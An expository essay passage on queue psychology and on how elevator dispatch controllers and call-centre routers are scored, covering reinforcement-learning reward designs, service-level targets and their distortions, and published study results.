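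When the clerk in the earlier example always called the latest arrival, Cal and Dee both overtook Ben. Suppose that being overtaken is as bad as waiting three extra minutes, and overtaking someone is as good as waiting one minute less. Ben is then worse off by the equivalent of six minutes, while Cal and Dee each gain the equivalent of one, so the queue as a whole is worse off by the equivalent of four minutes. This is in addition to any harm from Ben's unusually long wait. A scheduler could account for the effect of overtaking by counting the pairs of people it serves out of order.

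The number of slips matters only if people notice and object to them. Maister observed that shoppers accept express checkouts, while diners often resent a restaurant that seats a couple ahead of a larger party who came first, even though both rules have a practical reason. On the phone, a caller with a billing dispute can't see that the system is putting password resets first. Announcing queue positions can reassure callers when calls are answered in order of arrival, but it can reveal every slip when some calls have priority. The caller with the billing dispute may hear that they were third in line and are now fifth.

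Batt and Terwiesch (2013), in *Waiting Patiently*, looked for the effect of overtaking in a hospital's records. They used timestamps from about 180,000 emergency visits to work out what each patient in the waiting room could have seen. Patients did not know one another's priority and could sit anywhere, so they had to infer a good deal. For patients of moderate severity, the estimated effects on the chance of leaving before treatment were:

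| What happened in the waiting room | Change in the chance of leaving |
|---|---|
| One more person was waiting | +0.5 percentage points |
| Someone sicker arrived | +1 point |
| Someone less sick arrived | No discernible effect |
| Someone went in for treatment, in order of arrival | −0.6 points |
| Someone went in for treatment, out of order | No significant effect |
| The triage nurse ordered a diagnostic test for the patient | −1.8 points |

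One more person in the room had the same effect on whether patients left as another 15 minutes of waiting. At that rate, ordering a test early reduced departures as much as cutting the wait by nearly an hour, although it didn't shorten the wait. This supports Maister's claim that people want to get started, at least as judged by whether they stay. But patients may also stay to hear the test result, even if waiting for it feels no better.

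Batt and Terwiesch conclude that patients are sensitive to others jumping the line. The null result for out-of-order departures fits this if resentment cancels out the encouragement of seeing the room empty. But the same result would appear if patients felt no resentment and cared only about being treated soon, because a later arrival going in, unlike an earlier one, leaves the number of people ahead of them unchanged. The effect of sicker arrivals is also ambiguous, because patients may be reacting to the longer wait these arrivals cause rather than to being overtaken.

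A field experiment in *A Market for Time* (2003) comes closer to separating fairness from lost time. A stranger offered people in line up to $10 to be allowed to cut in. Most people agreed, and higher offers made them more likely to, but only a small minority took the money. If the money had mattered only as payment for lost minutes, those who agreed should have accepted it. They may instead have taken a high offer as a sign of how badly the stranger needed to get ahead. Either way, these people minded being overtaken less when they were asked first, or at least didn't insist on being paid for it, whereas people in a queue reordered by a scheduler are rarely asked.

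People can also dislike their position in a fair queue, where nobody has lost a place to anyone else. In *Last-Place Aversion in Queues*, Buell combined observations at a grocery store with four online studies of virtual queues and found that people in last place were less satisfied with the wait and more likely to switch queues or give up. *Switching lines at the store won't really make your wait shorter* (2017) reports that they were about 20% less satisfied than the others and that one in five switched, which made their waits considerably longer. According to MSI's *Your Customers Don't Want to Be Last in Line*, people in last place were twice as likely to switch or leave, and defections fell by 43.5% when Buell arranged the queue so that nobody seemed to be last. Buell thinks people dislike being last partly because having no one behind them makes them less sure that the wait is worthwhile.

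In Buell's queues, people were more likely to stay when someone joined behind them, but emergency department patients were more likely to leave when a new patient arrived. This is probably because a new patient may be treated before those already waiting, whereas a shopper who joins the back of a line doesn't take anyone's place.

### What a dispatcher can change

A dispatcher can affect some of these things by choosing whom to serve and others through what it displays or announces, but it can't affect all of them.

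| Factor | Decisions | Displays and messages | Ordinary logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to do | No | Yes | No |
| Getting started | Yes, by making first contact early | Partly, by confirming the request | Yes, if they time the first contact |
| Anxiety | Only indirectly, by being reliable | Partly, by reassuring people | No |
| Uncertainty | Yes, by making waits more regular | Yes, with accurate estimates | Actual waits, but not what people expected |
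| Explanation | No | Yes | Only if the system saves its messages |
| Order of service | Yes | Partly, by explaining the rule | Usually for calls, seldom for people on a landing |
| Being visibly last | No | Yes, by hiding or showing the queue | Position yes, what people could see no |
| Value of the service | No | No | Sometimes, as the type of call |
| Company | Hardly | Hardly | Seldom |

The dispatcher has little control over the order in which people board from a crowded landing. It can send a car, but the last person to arrive may be standing nearest the doors and board first. If the car fills up, those left behind have to press the button again, and the log records a new hall call with a wait of zero.

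Displays also change how the dispatcher's decisions affect passengers. In the two-elevator example from the start, car B needs 50 seconds to reach the woman on floor 12. Suppose five people then call from floor 3, and B could collect them on the way. The stop would delay her by 20 seconds and save each of them 15. A controller that minimises the total wait makes the stop, because it saves 75 seconds and adds only 20. But if a screen on floor 12 is counting down to B's arrival, she will see the number jump up by 20 seconds, which a reward based on the sum of waits does not take into account.

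Engineers could penalize the controller for every second it overruns an announced time. The screen would be more trustworthy, but the controller would also keep to plans that a new call had made worse, and the five people on floor 3 would wait longer. How large the penalty should be depends on how much a missed estimate bothers people compared with a longer wait. Kumar, Kalwani and Dada's experiments suggest that missed estimates do bother people, but the experiments used animated queues at a counter, which are a poor basis for setting a penalty in an elevator lobby.

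Logs could include more about uncertainty, information and fairness than they usually do. A system can easily save each estimate it announces, each revision and each time it serves people out of order. Batt and Terwiesch used the hospital's timestamps to reconstruct who was in the room, who had overtaken whom and who had already had a test ordered, without interviewing patients. But the hospital did not record when patients gave up and left. It closed a patient's record only after staff had called the name three times without an answer, on average more than four hours after the patient arrived.

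## Learned elevator controllers and the rewards they were given

Researchers who train elevator controllers have left uncertainty, explanations and overtaking out of the reward. The published rewards measure time, sometimes with extra terms for energy or full cars. They differ mainly in how heavily they weight long waits and whether they include time in the car. *Agents and Reinforcement Learning*, an article for programmers, uses elevators to explain the appeal of reinforcement learning, on the grounds that "once preferences are known, we're almost done", but the researchers in the elevator studies chose the preferences themselves.

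### Four cars in a ten-storey building

The best-known of these controllers comes from Crites and Barto's 1996 paper, *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a ten-storey building with four cars during an hour of the afternoon rush, when most people are heading down to the lobby. Each car had its own learning program, or agent. The agent chose whether the moving car stopped at a floor or carried on when both were possible, and fixed rules controlled everything else.

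The buttons and cars can be in at least 10²² different combinations, far too many for a table of best choices. Instead, each agent used a small neural network to estimate Q(x, a), the total future cost if the car takes action a in situation x and every later choice is the best available. This method is called Q-learning. After each choice, the training moves the estimate a little towards

target = R + e^(−βΔ) × (lowest Q at the next decision)

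where R is the cost that has built up since the choice, Δ is the number of seconds until the next one, and β = 0.01 sets how quickly later costs lose weight. Suppose the agent's estimate for stopping at floor 7 is 50 points. The car stops, and by the next decision, ten seconds later, 6 points of cost have built up and the better of the two new options has an estimated cost of 55. The target is 6 + e^(−0.1) × 55, or about 55.8, so the estimate for stopping rises slightly.

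R covered everyone waiting in the building, whichever car collected them, so an agent could lower its own penalty by leaving a call to a better-placed car. The agents chose almost at random at first, then increasingly took the option with the lower predicted penalty. Training covered 60,000 hours of simulated rush-hour traffic, nearly seven years, and took four days on a workstation.

### How heavily a long wait counted

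Crites and Barto considered four objectives: the mean wait, the mean combined wait and ride time, the share of passengers who wait more than 60 seconds, and the sum of squared waits. They chose the last because minimizing it keeps waits short and encourages fair service.

The reward they actually used is steeper than a square. At each instant it charges the square of every passenger's wait so far, and the agent adds up these charges over time. Without the discounting, a passenger who ends up waiting T seconds therefore costs

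∫₀ᵀ w² dw = T³/3

and doubling the wait multiplies the cost by eight, where a squared wait would multiply it by four. Discounting softens this somewhat. With β = 0.01, a passenger who arrives just as the agent makes a decision costs about 6.4 times as much for a 60-second wait as for a 30-second one. To get a true squared wait, they would have had to charge w per second instead of w², which adds up to T²/2.

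The reward did not penalize time in the car, so the controller could have added any amount of travel time to save one second of waiting on a landing. The waiting weight is the number of seconds of travel a person would accept to avoid one second of waiting, and this reward sets it at infinity.

### The people behind the button

A simulator records when each passenger arrives, but a real elevator system registers only the first press of a button. Crites and Barto therefore tried two rewards. The "omniscient" reward used every passenger's true wait, while the "on-line" reward used estimates of the later arrivals based on the button presses.

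Suppose a car leaves floor 7 and someone presses the down button 50 seconds later. The on-line reward takes the arrival rate λ to be 1/50, or 0.02 people a second, and assumes that people turn up at random at that rate. If the button stays lit for b seconds, someone who arrives τ seconds after the press waits b − τ. Again leaving out the discounting, the first passenger costs b³/3, and the expected cost of everyone who arrives later is

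∫₀ᵇ λ(b − τ)³/3 dτ = λb⁴/12

For a button lit for 60 seconds, that gives 72,000 points for the first passenger and 21,600 for an expected 1.2 others.

An arrival rate estimated from a single gap is very rough. If someone presses the button two seconds after a car has left, λ is 0.5 a second, or 30 new people a minute. In *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a longer account of the same work, Crites and Barto (1998) capped λ at 0.04 so that such gaps wouldn't destabilise the training. But in the busiest ten minutes of their simulated hour, people arrived at each upper floor at 0.06 a second, so the capped estimate missed at least a third of the later arrivals.

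The crude estimate seems to have done little harm. In 1996 they reported that on-line rewards worked "somewhat better" than omniscient ones, presumably because the algorithm was learning averages anyway. In the 1998 results, the controller trained on true waits did slightly better, with a mean wait of 15.2 seconds against 15.3 for the one trained on estimates. Neither result means much. The 1998 paper also compares different lengths of training, using one training run for each, and the controller with 15,000 hours of training had a mean wait 0.4 seconds longer than the one with 7,500. Extra training probably doesn't make a controller worse, so the 0.4-second gap looks like luck in one of the runs, and the 0.1-second gap could easily be luck too.

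The test also favored the estimate, because simulated people arrived independently of one another, as the formula assumes. In a real office, five colleagues going to lunch together press the button once, and the on-line reward would count them as one person plus the people expected to arrive later.

The agents also used the buttons to decide where to stop. In a set of shorter training runs, the mean squared wait was 370 when the agents had the time since each button was pressed, 471 when they had only which buttons were lit, and 1,161 when they had no button information. The gap between 471 and 1,161 is too large to put down to chance, but the gap between 370 and 471 is unreliable because it reversed when the agents also had less information about the other cars.

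### Where the measures disagree

Crites and Barto trained on downward traffic only, then tested the controllers under three conditions. These are results from the second, which added two people a minute going up from the lobby:

| Controller | Mean wait | Mean squared wait | Mean ride | Waits over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECTOR | 27.3 s | 1,252 s² | 27.5 s | 9.24% |
| ESA | 18.0 s | 524 s² | 32.0 s | 1.56% |
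| FIM | 17.9 s | 476 s² | 31.0 s | 0.50% |
| Learned, one shared network | 16.9 s | 476 s² | 25.8 s | 1.53% |
| Learned, separate networks | 16.9 s | 468 s² | 25.8 s | 1.40% |

SECTOR divides the building into zones, as many real systems do. ESA and FIM search for the best plan after every event, assuming that nobody else will arrive. ESA searches for the plan that would empty the building fastest, and FIM for the one that would minimise squared waits, so FIM's objective was close to that of the learned controllers.

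The learned controllers' mean wait was a second shorter than FIM's, but they left far more passengers waiting over a minute. With roughly 900 passengers an hour in the simulated building, this was 13 or 14 people an hour, compared with four or five under FIM.

FIM and the shared network tied on mean squared wait. The mean square is the squared mean plus the variance, so the variance was about 156 for FIM's waits and about 190 for the network's. The network's shorter average wait offset its higher variance. By this measure the two controllers are equally good, although one of them leaves nine more people an hour waiting over a minute. The cubic penalty used in training would probably have favoured FIM, because it gives even more weight to the longest waits.

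This reversal occurred in only one of the three conditions. With downward traffic alone, the learned controllers beat FIM on every measure, and with twice as much upward traffic they again left fewer people waiting over a minute (2.40% and 2.49%, against 3.10% for FIM). Their training had included no upward traffic, and in the tests a fixed rule made every upward-moving car stop for every upward call. The results show that the choice of measure can determine which controller performs best, but not that learned controllers generally do worse for the passengers who wait longest.

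Rides were about five seconds shorter than under FIM, a bigger reduction than in waiting times, although the reward did not count ride time. Crites and Barto don't explain why. Perhaps a car that makes fewer stops on the way down delivers its passengers sooner and returns sooner for the next ones. SECTOR's rides were nearly as short, so short rides are not hard to achieve if waits don't matter. The shorter rides were a fortunate side effect, since the same reward would favour a slow detour in a building where the detour picked people up sooner.

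### A gain of 2.65%

In *Marginalizing Out Future Passengers in Group Elevator Control*, a 2003 conference paper that went online later, Nikovski and Brand (2012) called the approach well founded and promising, but "completely impractical" for commercial systems. The two researchers, who developed the risk-averse scheduler at Mitsubishi Electric's American laboratory, wrote that the approach had needed 60,000 hours of simulated operation for a single traffic pattern and had reduced waiting by only 2.65% compared with much faster algorithms.

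The 2.65% figure matches the results for downward traffic, where the best learned controller had a mean wait of 14.7 seconds and ESA had 15.1. Of the available comparisons, this one shows the smallest gain. ESA was given the number of people waiting on each floor, which a real system would not know. A version of ESA that had to estimate the queues averaged 15.8 seconds and FIM averaged 16.0, so the learned controller's mean wait was 7% and 8% shorter than theirs. Its gain over ESA itself was more than 11% when waits and rides were counted together. However, the 0.4-second difference in mean wait between the learned controller and ESA is no larger than the difference that chance apparently made between two training runs.

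The objection about computing time is weaker now. Four days at 100 million instructions a second is about 35 trillion instructions, which one core of a modern processor can run in about an hour. But Nikovski and Brand also pointed out that Crites and Barto had reported nothing about the morning rush, which usually determines whether a building has enough elevators.

A good elevator controller has to allow for people who haven't arrived yet. If someone on floor 9 presses a button in the morning and the nearest car is the only one in the lobby, sending it gives that person the shortest wait, but the lobby fills up while the car collects one passenger. A learned controller can learn this from experience, because the crowd in the lobby adds to its later penalties. Nikovski and Brand calculated the effect directly. If people reach the lobby at a rate λ and the last car left at time T₀, about λ(t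 − T₀) of them are waiting at time t. Adding this up until the next car arrives gives the lobby waiting time that each possible assignment would cause, with an adjustment for cars already parked there. They reported waits 5% to 55% shorter than the state of the art in simulated morning traffic, so it wasn't clear that a controller needed training for this purpose.

### One controller, three rewards

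Later researchers had far more computing power and larger neural networks, a combination known as deep reinforcement learning. Wan, Lee and Shin (2024), in *Traffic pattern-aware elevator dispatching via deep reinforcement learning*, used it for a simulated 20-storey building with four cars and 1,200 occupants. They also ran something close to a controlled experiment on the reward, training the same network three times on the evening rush and changing only what a waiting passenger costs per second:

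| Cost per second after waiting w seconds | Total for a wait of T seconds | Mean wait | Longest wait in a day | Mean ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 21.99 s | 248 s | 44.8 s |
| w | T²/2 | 22.00 s | 222 s | 44.8 s |
| w² | T³/3 | 22.29 s | 203 s | 45.2 s |

The totals leave out discounting. The bottom row is the charge that Crites and Barto had used.

The steepest reward cut the longest wait by 45 seconds and presumably shortened a few others somewhat, but it added 0.3 seconds to the mean. If each of the 1,200 occupants makes one trip, total waiting rises by six minutes. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse the fourth minute of a wait is than the first, which the simulation can't measure.

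The differences are also uncertain. The longest wait varied a lot between the ten test days, and with only one controller trained on each reward, the ranking of the middle row could be luck. Still, the longest wait falls as the penalty gets steeper, as one would expect. The mean wait didn't improve, though it did for Brand and Nikovski when they switched their planner from expected waits to expected squared waits. Perhaps that improvement depended on their building or method, and engineers can't count on it.

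Wan and colleagues chose the middle reward for the rest of their work, as a compromise between short waits and fair ones. They trained on this reward but judged the results by the mean wait. Their formula has a term for time in the car, but they set its multiplier to zero, as Crites and Barto had in effect done.

The final controller had a mean wait of 47.6 seconds over a full simulated day, compared with 66.6 seconds for a rule that assigns cars by estimated arrival time. Some of that advantage came from giving the controller the passenger arrival rate at each floor. Without these rates, the mean wait was 52.2 seconds. In most of the tests, they were the exact rates the simulator used to generate passengers. A real building would have to estimate them from past traffic and update them with passenger counts, which hall buttons don't provide. When the simulated traffic departed from the expected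 pattern, combining past and current counts worked better than using either alone.

### Six elevators in Amsterdam

For *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025) recorded the hall calls and the floor buttons pressed inside the cars in a 15-floor building with six elevators at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in June 2023. They reconstructed where people were going by matching each hall call with the floor buttons that followed it, but they could not tell how many people there were. They therefore drew a group size at random for each floor button, from a distribution that an earlier study had fitted to passengers in other buildings. The number of people affected by each wait in their simulator is thus an informed guess, although the times and places of the trips are real.

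Their controller makes a decision only when someone presses a hall button, and can send one, two or three elevators. With six elevators, this gives 6 + 15 + 20 = 41 options. The reward has more parts than the earlier ones:

| Event | Points | Equivalent in seconds of one person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Each passenger waiting or riding, per 0.1 s | −0.01 | 0.1 |
| Each moving elevator, per 0.1 s | −0.01 | 0.1 |
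| A passenger boards | +2 | 20 |
| A passenger gets out | +2 | 20 |
| A full elevator stops for a hall call | −10 | 100 |
| No elevator goes to a hall call (one version only) | −100 | 1,000 |

Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet balanced these terms by hand, and none of the numbers came from passengers. The first row penalizes a second in the car as much as a second on the landing, which gives a waiting weight of 1, whereas the two earlier rewards implied an infinite weight. The second row accounts for energy by penalizing each second that one elevator moves as much as each second that one person waits. The penalty for stopping a full car discourages the controller from answering a call without taking anyone on board.

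The bonuses for boarding and getting out are meant to speed up learning by giving the controller more early feedback about good decisions. Each passenger adds 4 points however long the trip takes and subtracts 0.1 points for each second of it, so anyone whose whole journey takes less than 40 seconds raises the score. More passengers can therefore mean a higher score even if everybody waits longer. When Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet made the groups 1.5 times as large, the learned controller and the rule-based one they compared it with both earned more reward, although the average wait went up. The bonuses matter less within a single day, because each passenger boards and gets out only once whatever the controller does, but the score can't be used to compare service on different days.

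The discounting is also unusual, because it reduces later rewards by 5% for each hall call that comes in between, regardless of how much time passes. The controller therefore gives future waits less weight when the building is busy. When a call comes every two seconds, 15 calls arrive in half a minute, and a wait that far ahead counts less than half as much as one now. If calls come only every half a minute, that wait loses about 5% of its weight. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet tried discounting by elapsed time, but training became unstable and waits got longer.

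On test data, the learned controller beat the rule-based one by about 2 seconds per passenger, or roughly 10%. The paper uses "waiting time" and "travel time" almost interchangeably for this result, though a baseline of around 20 seconds sounds more like a wait than a whole journey. The rule-based controller picks the car that adds least to everyone's total journey time. It is a serious comparison because many ThyssenKrupp elevators still use it.

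Most of the gain seems to have come from sending more than one elevator. When the learned controller could send only one, as the rule does, it did only slightly better than the rule, with similar waits and energy use. When it could send two, it cut waits but used more energy. A hand-written rule that could send two elevators in quiet periods might have achieved much of the same gain, but Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet didn't test one. Sending a second car may also annoy its passengers if it stops at a landing where everyone has just left, and the reward would include the time they lose but not their irritation.

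Allowing a third elevator made the results slightly worse. A perfect learner could have ignored the extra options and done no worse, so the controller had not found the best policy for its reward. Some of a learned controller's behavior reflects the limits of its training rather than what its designers wanted.

### Scores that lose people

In the most extreme case, a controller with a sensible reward learned almost nothing. *Application of Deep Q Learning with Simulation Results for Elevator Optimization* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) simulated one elevator in an eight-storey office building for about 200 workers. The penalty was the number of people waiting multiplied by the time that had passed, which adds up to total waiting time. The elevator delivered 31 people in the best of the listed training runs through the working day and two in the worst.

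The program's running totals would have ranked these runs in the opposite order, because they covered only people who had arrived. The total time was 160,457 seconds for the run that delivered 31 people and 9,980 for the run that delivered two. The training penalty didn't have this flaw, because it also counted everyone still on a landing. Cao and colleagues blame the failure on their mathematical model, which they think didn't suit such random traffic. But their published pseudocode also subtracts the estimated value of the next situation, whereas Q-learning adds it. If the program did the same, that alone could have ruined the training.

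*Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems for learning algorithms, includes an elevator task whose objective can leave some people out. The goal is to minimise the total waiting time of the passengers the elevator transports, and new arrivals join a floor's queue only if it is shorter than a fixed limit. If the limit is five and five people are already waiting, the next person to arrive is not counted, much as the Social Security Administration's average left out callers who heard that the lines were full. A bonus for delivering people to the ground floor counteracts this, since a controller that leaves a queue full misses the bonus for everyone in it. The effect depends on the size of the bonus, which the designer has to choose.

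### What manufacturers have described

It is hard to find out how much elevator controllers in real buildings learn. Crites and Barto complained in 1998 that manufacturers' descriptions of their algorithms were often vague, because the companies wrote them for marketing and did not want to help competitors. They did find several systems that used some learning. One kept statistics on the traffic, tested different weights for waiting, travel, crowding and power use in a built-in simulator, and switched to the best ones.

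In a system that Markon and colleagues described in 1994, a neural network first learned to imitate an existing controller made by the Japanese company Fujitec. Training then adjusted individual weights in whichever direction improved performance. In simulation, this shortened the mean wait by about a second in a typical building and by almost four seconds in a building with more unusual traffic. Starting from a working controller also makes service adequate from the first day, though the network may never move far from the behavior it copied.

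More recent work at Mitsubishi Electric uses learning to predict passengers and leaves the choice of car to an ordinary scheduler. Zhang, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Networks for Predictive Group Elevator Control*, trained a neural network on the simulated paths of people walking around an office floor to estimate whether someone was heading for the elevators. The scheduler can then send a car before anyone presses a button. In simulated evening traffic, this cut the mean wait by more than 50% when traffic was light and by around 15% when it was moderate.

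These gains are much larger than those usually produced by a better choice among cars, because they come from new information. The building collects it by tracking people as they walk, for example through their ID badges, cameras or reflections of Wi-Fi signals. Some occupants may mind being tracked more than they mind waiting, but the scheduler minimises only the mean wait. Wrong predictions may also make people elsewhere in the building wait longer, for example when a car goes up for someone who is only walking to the kitchen. Zhang and colleagues therefore send a car only when the predicted probability is above a threshold.

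They also state that controllers in industry usually ignore future arrivals. If so, most commercial systems in 2022 lacked the main advantage that Crites and Barto's method offered in the 1990s.

Manufacturers are still interested in reinforcement learning. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) filed a Chinese patent application in February 2026 for a Hitachi subsidiary in Guangzhou, describing an energy-saving controller that combines reinforcement learning with live monitoring. It would collect the number of people waiting instead of guessing it from button presses. The application doesn't establish that anyone has installed the controller.

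For the systems with published tests, the objectives and the evidence compare as follows:

| System | What the reward or score counts | Test | Did anyone ask passengers about their experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crites and Barto | Squared waits, added up over time | Simulation, 10 floors, 4 cars | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mean wait | Simulation, 8 floors | No |
| Cao and colleagues | Sum of waits | Simulation, 8 floors, 1 car | No |
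| Wan and colleagues | Waits, with three different penalties | Simulation, 20 floors, 4 cars | No |
| Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet | Waiting, riding, movement and full cars, with bonuses | Simulation from real button presses, 15 floors, 6 cars | No |
| *Gym4ReaL* | Waits of transported passengers, with a bonus for deliveries | Simulation, 1 car | No |

Simulated passengers can't answer questions, so these researchers could have learned about experience only from a separate study of real people.

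### Expectations written in as rules

Passengers' preferences do enter these systems in one way, as rules about what a car may do. Crites and Barto didn't let a car pass a floor where someone wanted to get off, or turn round while it still had passengers to deliver in the direction it was going. They attributed both rules to "passenger expectations", and Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet give the same reason for theirs. A car might sometimes save time overall by going up two floors to collect someone before taking its passengers down, but the rules prevent the controller from trying this.

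According to Crites and Barto, elevators in Japan customarily signal which car will come as soon as someone presses the button, while in Western countries the signal usually comes only when the car slows down to stop. A Western controller can therefore reassign the call to another car until then. *Submodular Function Maximization for Group Elevator Scheduling* (2017) points out that waiting passengers don't notice such changes. Passengers in a Japanese lobby would notice, because they would already be standing in front of the doors of the car first announced.

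In Japan, engineers forbid controllers from switching a waiting passenger to a different car, even when the switch would save someone a minute. Elsewhere, a controller can switch cars without penalty to save half a second. To set a penalty between these extremes, an engineer would need to know how many more seconds people would wait to avoid being sent to a different door.

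## Call-centre targets, learned routing and automated agents

The researchers who trained elevator controllers chose their own rewards, but a call centre often has to work to a measure that someone else has written into a contract or an annual plan. A common measure is the service level, the share of callers whom agents answer within a set time, and a traditional target is 80% within 20 seconds. This measure penalises waits with the same sudden step as in the comparison of elevator plans. A 19-second wait carries no penalty, while waits of 21 seconds and 21 minutes carry the same one.

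### Callers who have already missed the target

Suppose a call centre's service level is the share of calls answered within 20 seconds, and an agent becomes free while two people are on hold. One has waited 25 seconds and the other 15. The first call is already late, so only answering the second, within five seconds, can raise the service level. A controller that maximised the service level exactly would take the second call, and would keep putting new callers ahead of the first for as long as they kept ringing. It might even leave an agent idle while the first caller waited, because an agent who takes a late call may be busy when the next person rings.

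The order in which agents answer calls can have a very large effect on the service level. In a hypothetical centre, a new caller joins the queue and an agent becomes free every 10 seconds, but six people are always on hold because of an earlier backlog. If agents answer in order of arrival, everyone waits 60 seconds and the service level is zero. If they always answer the newest caller, each new caller waits 10 seconds and the service level is close to 100%. The other five people stay on hold until calls slow down, perhaps for an hour. Once agents have answered everyone, the mean wait is about 60 seconds under either rule.

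In practice, most of those five would hang up. If the centre calculates its service level only from answered calls, their leaving would improve the score slightly.

### Good service in the quiet hours

A call centre can behave this way without a learned controller. Milner and Olsen (2008), in *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers*, describe one that served customers with and without contracts. It gave contract customers priority only in off-peak hours, when priority was worth least to them.

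Milner and Olsen show that, at least in their mathematical approximation, it is rational for the centre to give contract customers priority in quiet hours but not in the rush hour if the contract specifies a percentile of delay, such as 80% of calls answered within 20 seconds. Suppose a client's customers make 800 calls a day in quiet hours and 200 in the rush hour. If agents answer all 800 quiet-hour calls in time, the centre has met its target, and the contract doesn't limit how long the other 200 callers wait. Priority in quiet hours delays few other callers, but in the rush hour it would hold up the pay-as-you-go customers. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Some phone agreements have a catch* (2005), Olsen explains that those customers may bring in more revenue if they get good service, and may later sign contracts of their own. Contract customers can even get worse service than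 if they had signed nothing.

Milner and Olsen suggest adding a term for the second moment of delay, which is the mean squared wait. If the 800 quiet-hour callers wait 5 seconds each and the other 200 wait ten minutes, the mean square is

0.8 × 5² + 0.2 × 600² = 72,020

and nearly all of it comes from the rush hour. Cutting the rush-hour wait to five minutes lowers the figure to 18,020 but leaves the service level at exactly 80%. With the extra term, the centre therefore has a reason to help callers whom it can no longer answer on time. According to Washington University in St. Louis, the benefit to customers could be large without overburdening the centre. That conclusion comes from calculations, not from centres that had tried such contracts.

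*Staffing to Maximize Profit for Call Centers with Alternate Service-Level Agreements* (Baron and Milner, 2009) introduced a contract that measures performance over a short period, such as a rush hour, so a centre can't offset a bad rush hour with a good afternoon. An 80% target would still let the centre neglect a fifth of the callers within the rush hour.

### What an average leaves open

A manager who distrusts percentiles could instead set a target for the average speed of answer, as the Social Security Administration does, but Gurvich and Soh (2025) show in *What's in a Constraint?* that such a target is ambiguous. Suppose all callers want the same kind of service, and the manager wants the fewest agents that will keep the average wait at 30 seconds. The order of answering doesn't affect the average, so first come, first served and last come, first served both meet the target, although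 the first suits convex waiting costs and the second suits concave ones.

The manager can remove the ambiguity by insisting on first come, first served if there is only one kind of caller, but with several kinds, applying that rule within each kind isn't enough. If half the callers have billing questions and half have forgotten their passwords, an average wait of 30 seconds could mean 30 seconds for everyone, or 5 for one group and 55 for the other. Gurvich and Soh propose choosing the schedule that minimises a measure of dispersion weighted by how often each kind of caller rings. They also propose keeping the queue lengths in fixed proportions. Both approaches are consistent with convex costs.

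### Answering the phone instead of the post

Targets can also reduce the work that agents do between calls. At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), many phone staff also answer letters and correct taxpayers' accounts, but they can't easily switch between the phones and this other work. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2026), who heads an independent office within the agency, reported that phone staff spent nearly 1.3 million hours of the 2023 filing season waiting for calls, because the agency had staffed the phones heavily to meet a high "Level of Service" target. At 1.21 cases an hour, they could have closed more than 1.5 million cases in that time.

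The Advocate argues that this also generates calls, because people whose cases are stuck ring repeatedly or resend letters, which delays other cases further. If so, a phone target can create some of the demand that makes the target hard to meet. The agency has since lowered the target. In June, the National Taxpayer Advocate (2026) reported that the change had helped many people whose letters might otherwise have gone unanswered, with only a modest effect on the phone lines the target covers.

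Across all the agency's lines, the average hold rose from 8 minutes in the 2025 filing season to 14 in 2026. The lower target is probably not the main reason, since the agency also cut its customer service staff by 22% during 2025, and the target does not cover the worst lines.

In the 2026 season the agency achieved a 73% Level of Service, but staff answered only 21% of all calls. The measure covers one group of lines and excludes calls that go to automated systems or end before the caller joins the queue. On the line for people who can't pay their tax in full, staff answered 31% of calls, after an average hold of 45 minutes. On the line where people prove their identity to release a frozen refund, they answered 19%. Neither line counts towards the Level of Service, so a manager judged on that measure would gain nothing by moving staff to them.

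### Learning where to send each call

Learned routers could in principle avoid these distortions, because designers can choose any reward they can calculate. So far, researchers have mostly tested these routers on simulated calls or records of past calls.

Li and Karunarathne (2025), in *Optimising Call Centre Operations using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an eight-hour day at a centre with two agents, each quicker at one of two kinds of inquiry. The router used the length of each agent's queue and the type of inquiry to assign each caller permanently to one queue. The penalty was 1 point for every second a caller waited, 1 for every second an agent was idle, and 125 for every caller who hung up or whom the router sent to a full queue.

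They compared random routing with dynamic programming, which calculates the best choice in every situation from a simplified model of the centre, and with reinforcement learning in the full simulation.

| Router | Mean wait | Callers served | Callers who hung up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 127 s | 322 | 207 |
| Dynamic programming | 114 s | 344 | 185 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98 s | 366 | 163 |

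In Li and Karunarathne's study, reinforcement learning cut the mean wait by 23% compared with random routing, a weak baseline. They did not test the obvious rule of sending each caller to the shorter queue. Almost a third of callers still hung up, and no router could have prevented most of those hang-ups. About 528 people call on an average day, and the two agents would finish only about 409 calls even if each took only the inquiries they were quicker at and never paused.

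The penalty for a hang-up is also odd because Li and Karunarathne based it on the average wait under random routing, about 126 seconds, which is unrelated to how much callers mind giving up. If a caller has another three minutes to wait, staying on the line adds 180 penalty points and hanging up adds 125, so the score is better when the caller hangs up.

van Kempen, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration of effective UCB-based routing in skill-based queues on real-world data*, rewarded a router for the outcome of the call instead. A call was successful if the agent neither transferred the caller nor brought in a colleague. The simulation used the actual times of calls to a large US bank in 2001, with call lengths drawn from the same records.

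The router had to learn which groups of agents suited which callers. Every two minutes, it gave each pairing the score

share of successful calls so far + √(ln k / n)

where k is the number of two-minute periods so far and n is the number of calls that the pairing has handled. The second term is a bonus for pairings that the router knows little about. After 100 periods, a group that has succeeded in 90% of 1,000 calls scores 0.97, while a group that has succeeded in 80% of 50 calls scores 1.10. The router favours the second group until it has better evidence. It then chooses the mix of pairings with the highest total score that the agents have time to handle.

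This router achieved 99.0% of the success of an ideal router that knew everything from the start. The bank's groups of agents were about equally good with most callers, so random routing achieved 96.5%, which left little room for improvement. When van Kempen and colleagues exaggerated the differences between groups, the learned router still reached at least 98% of the ideal, while other rules fell as low as 60% on some days. A centre would need to know how much its own agents differ to judge whether such a system was worth buying.

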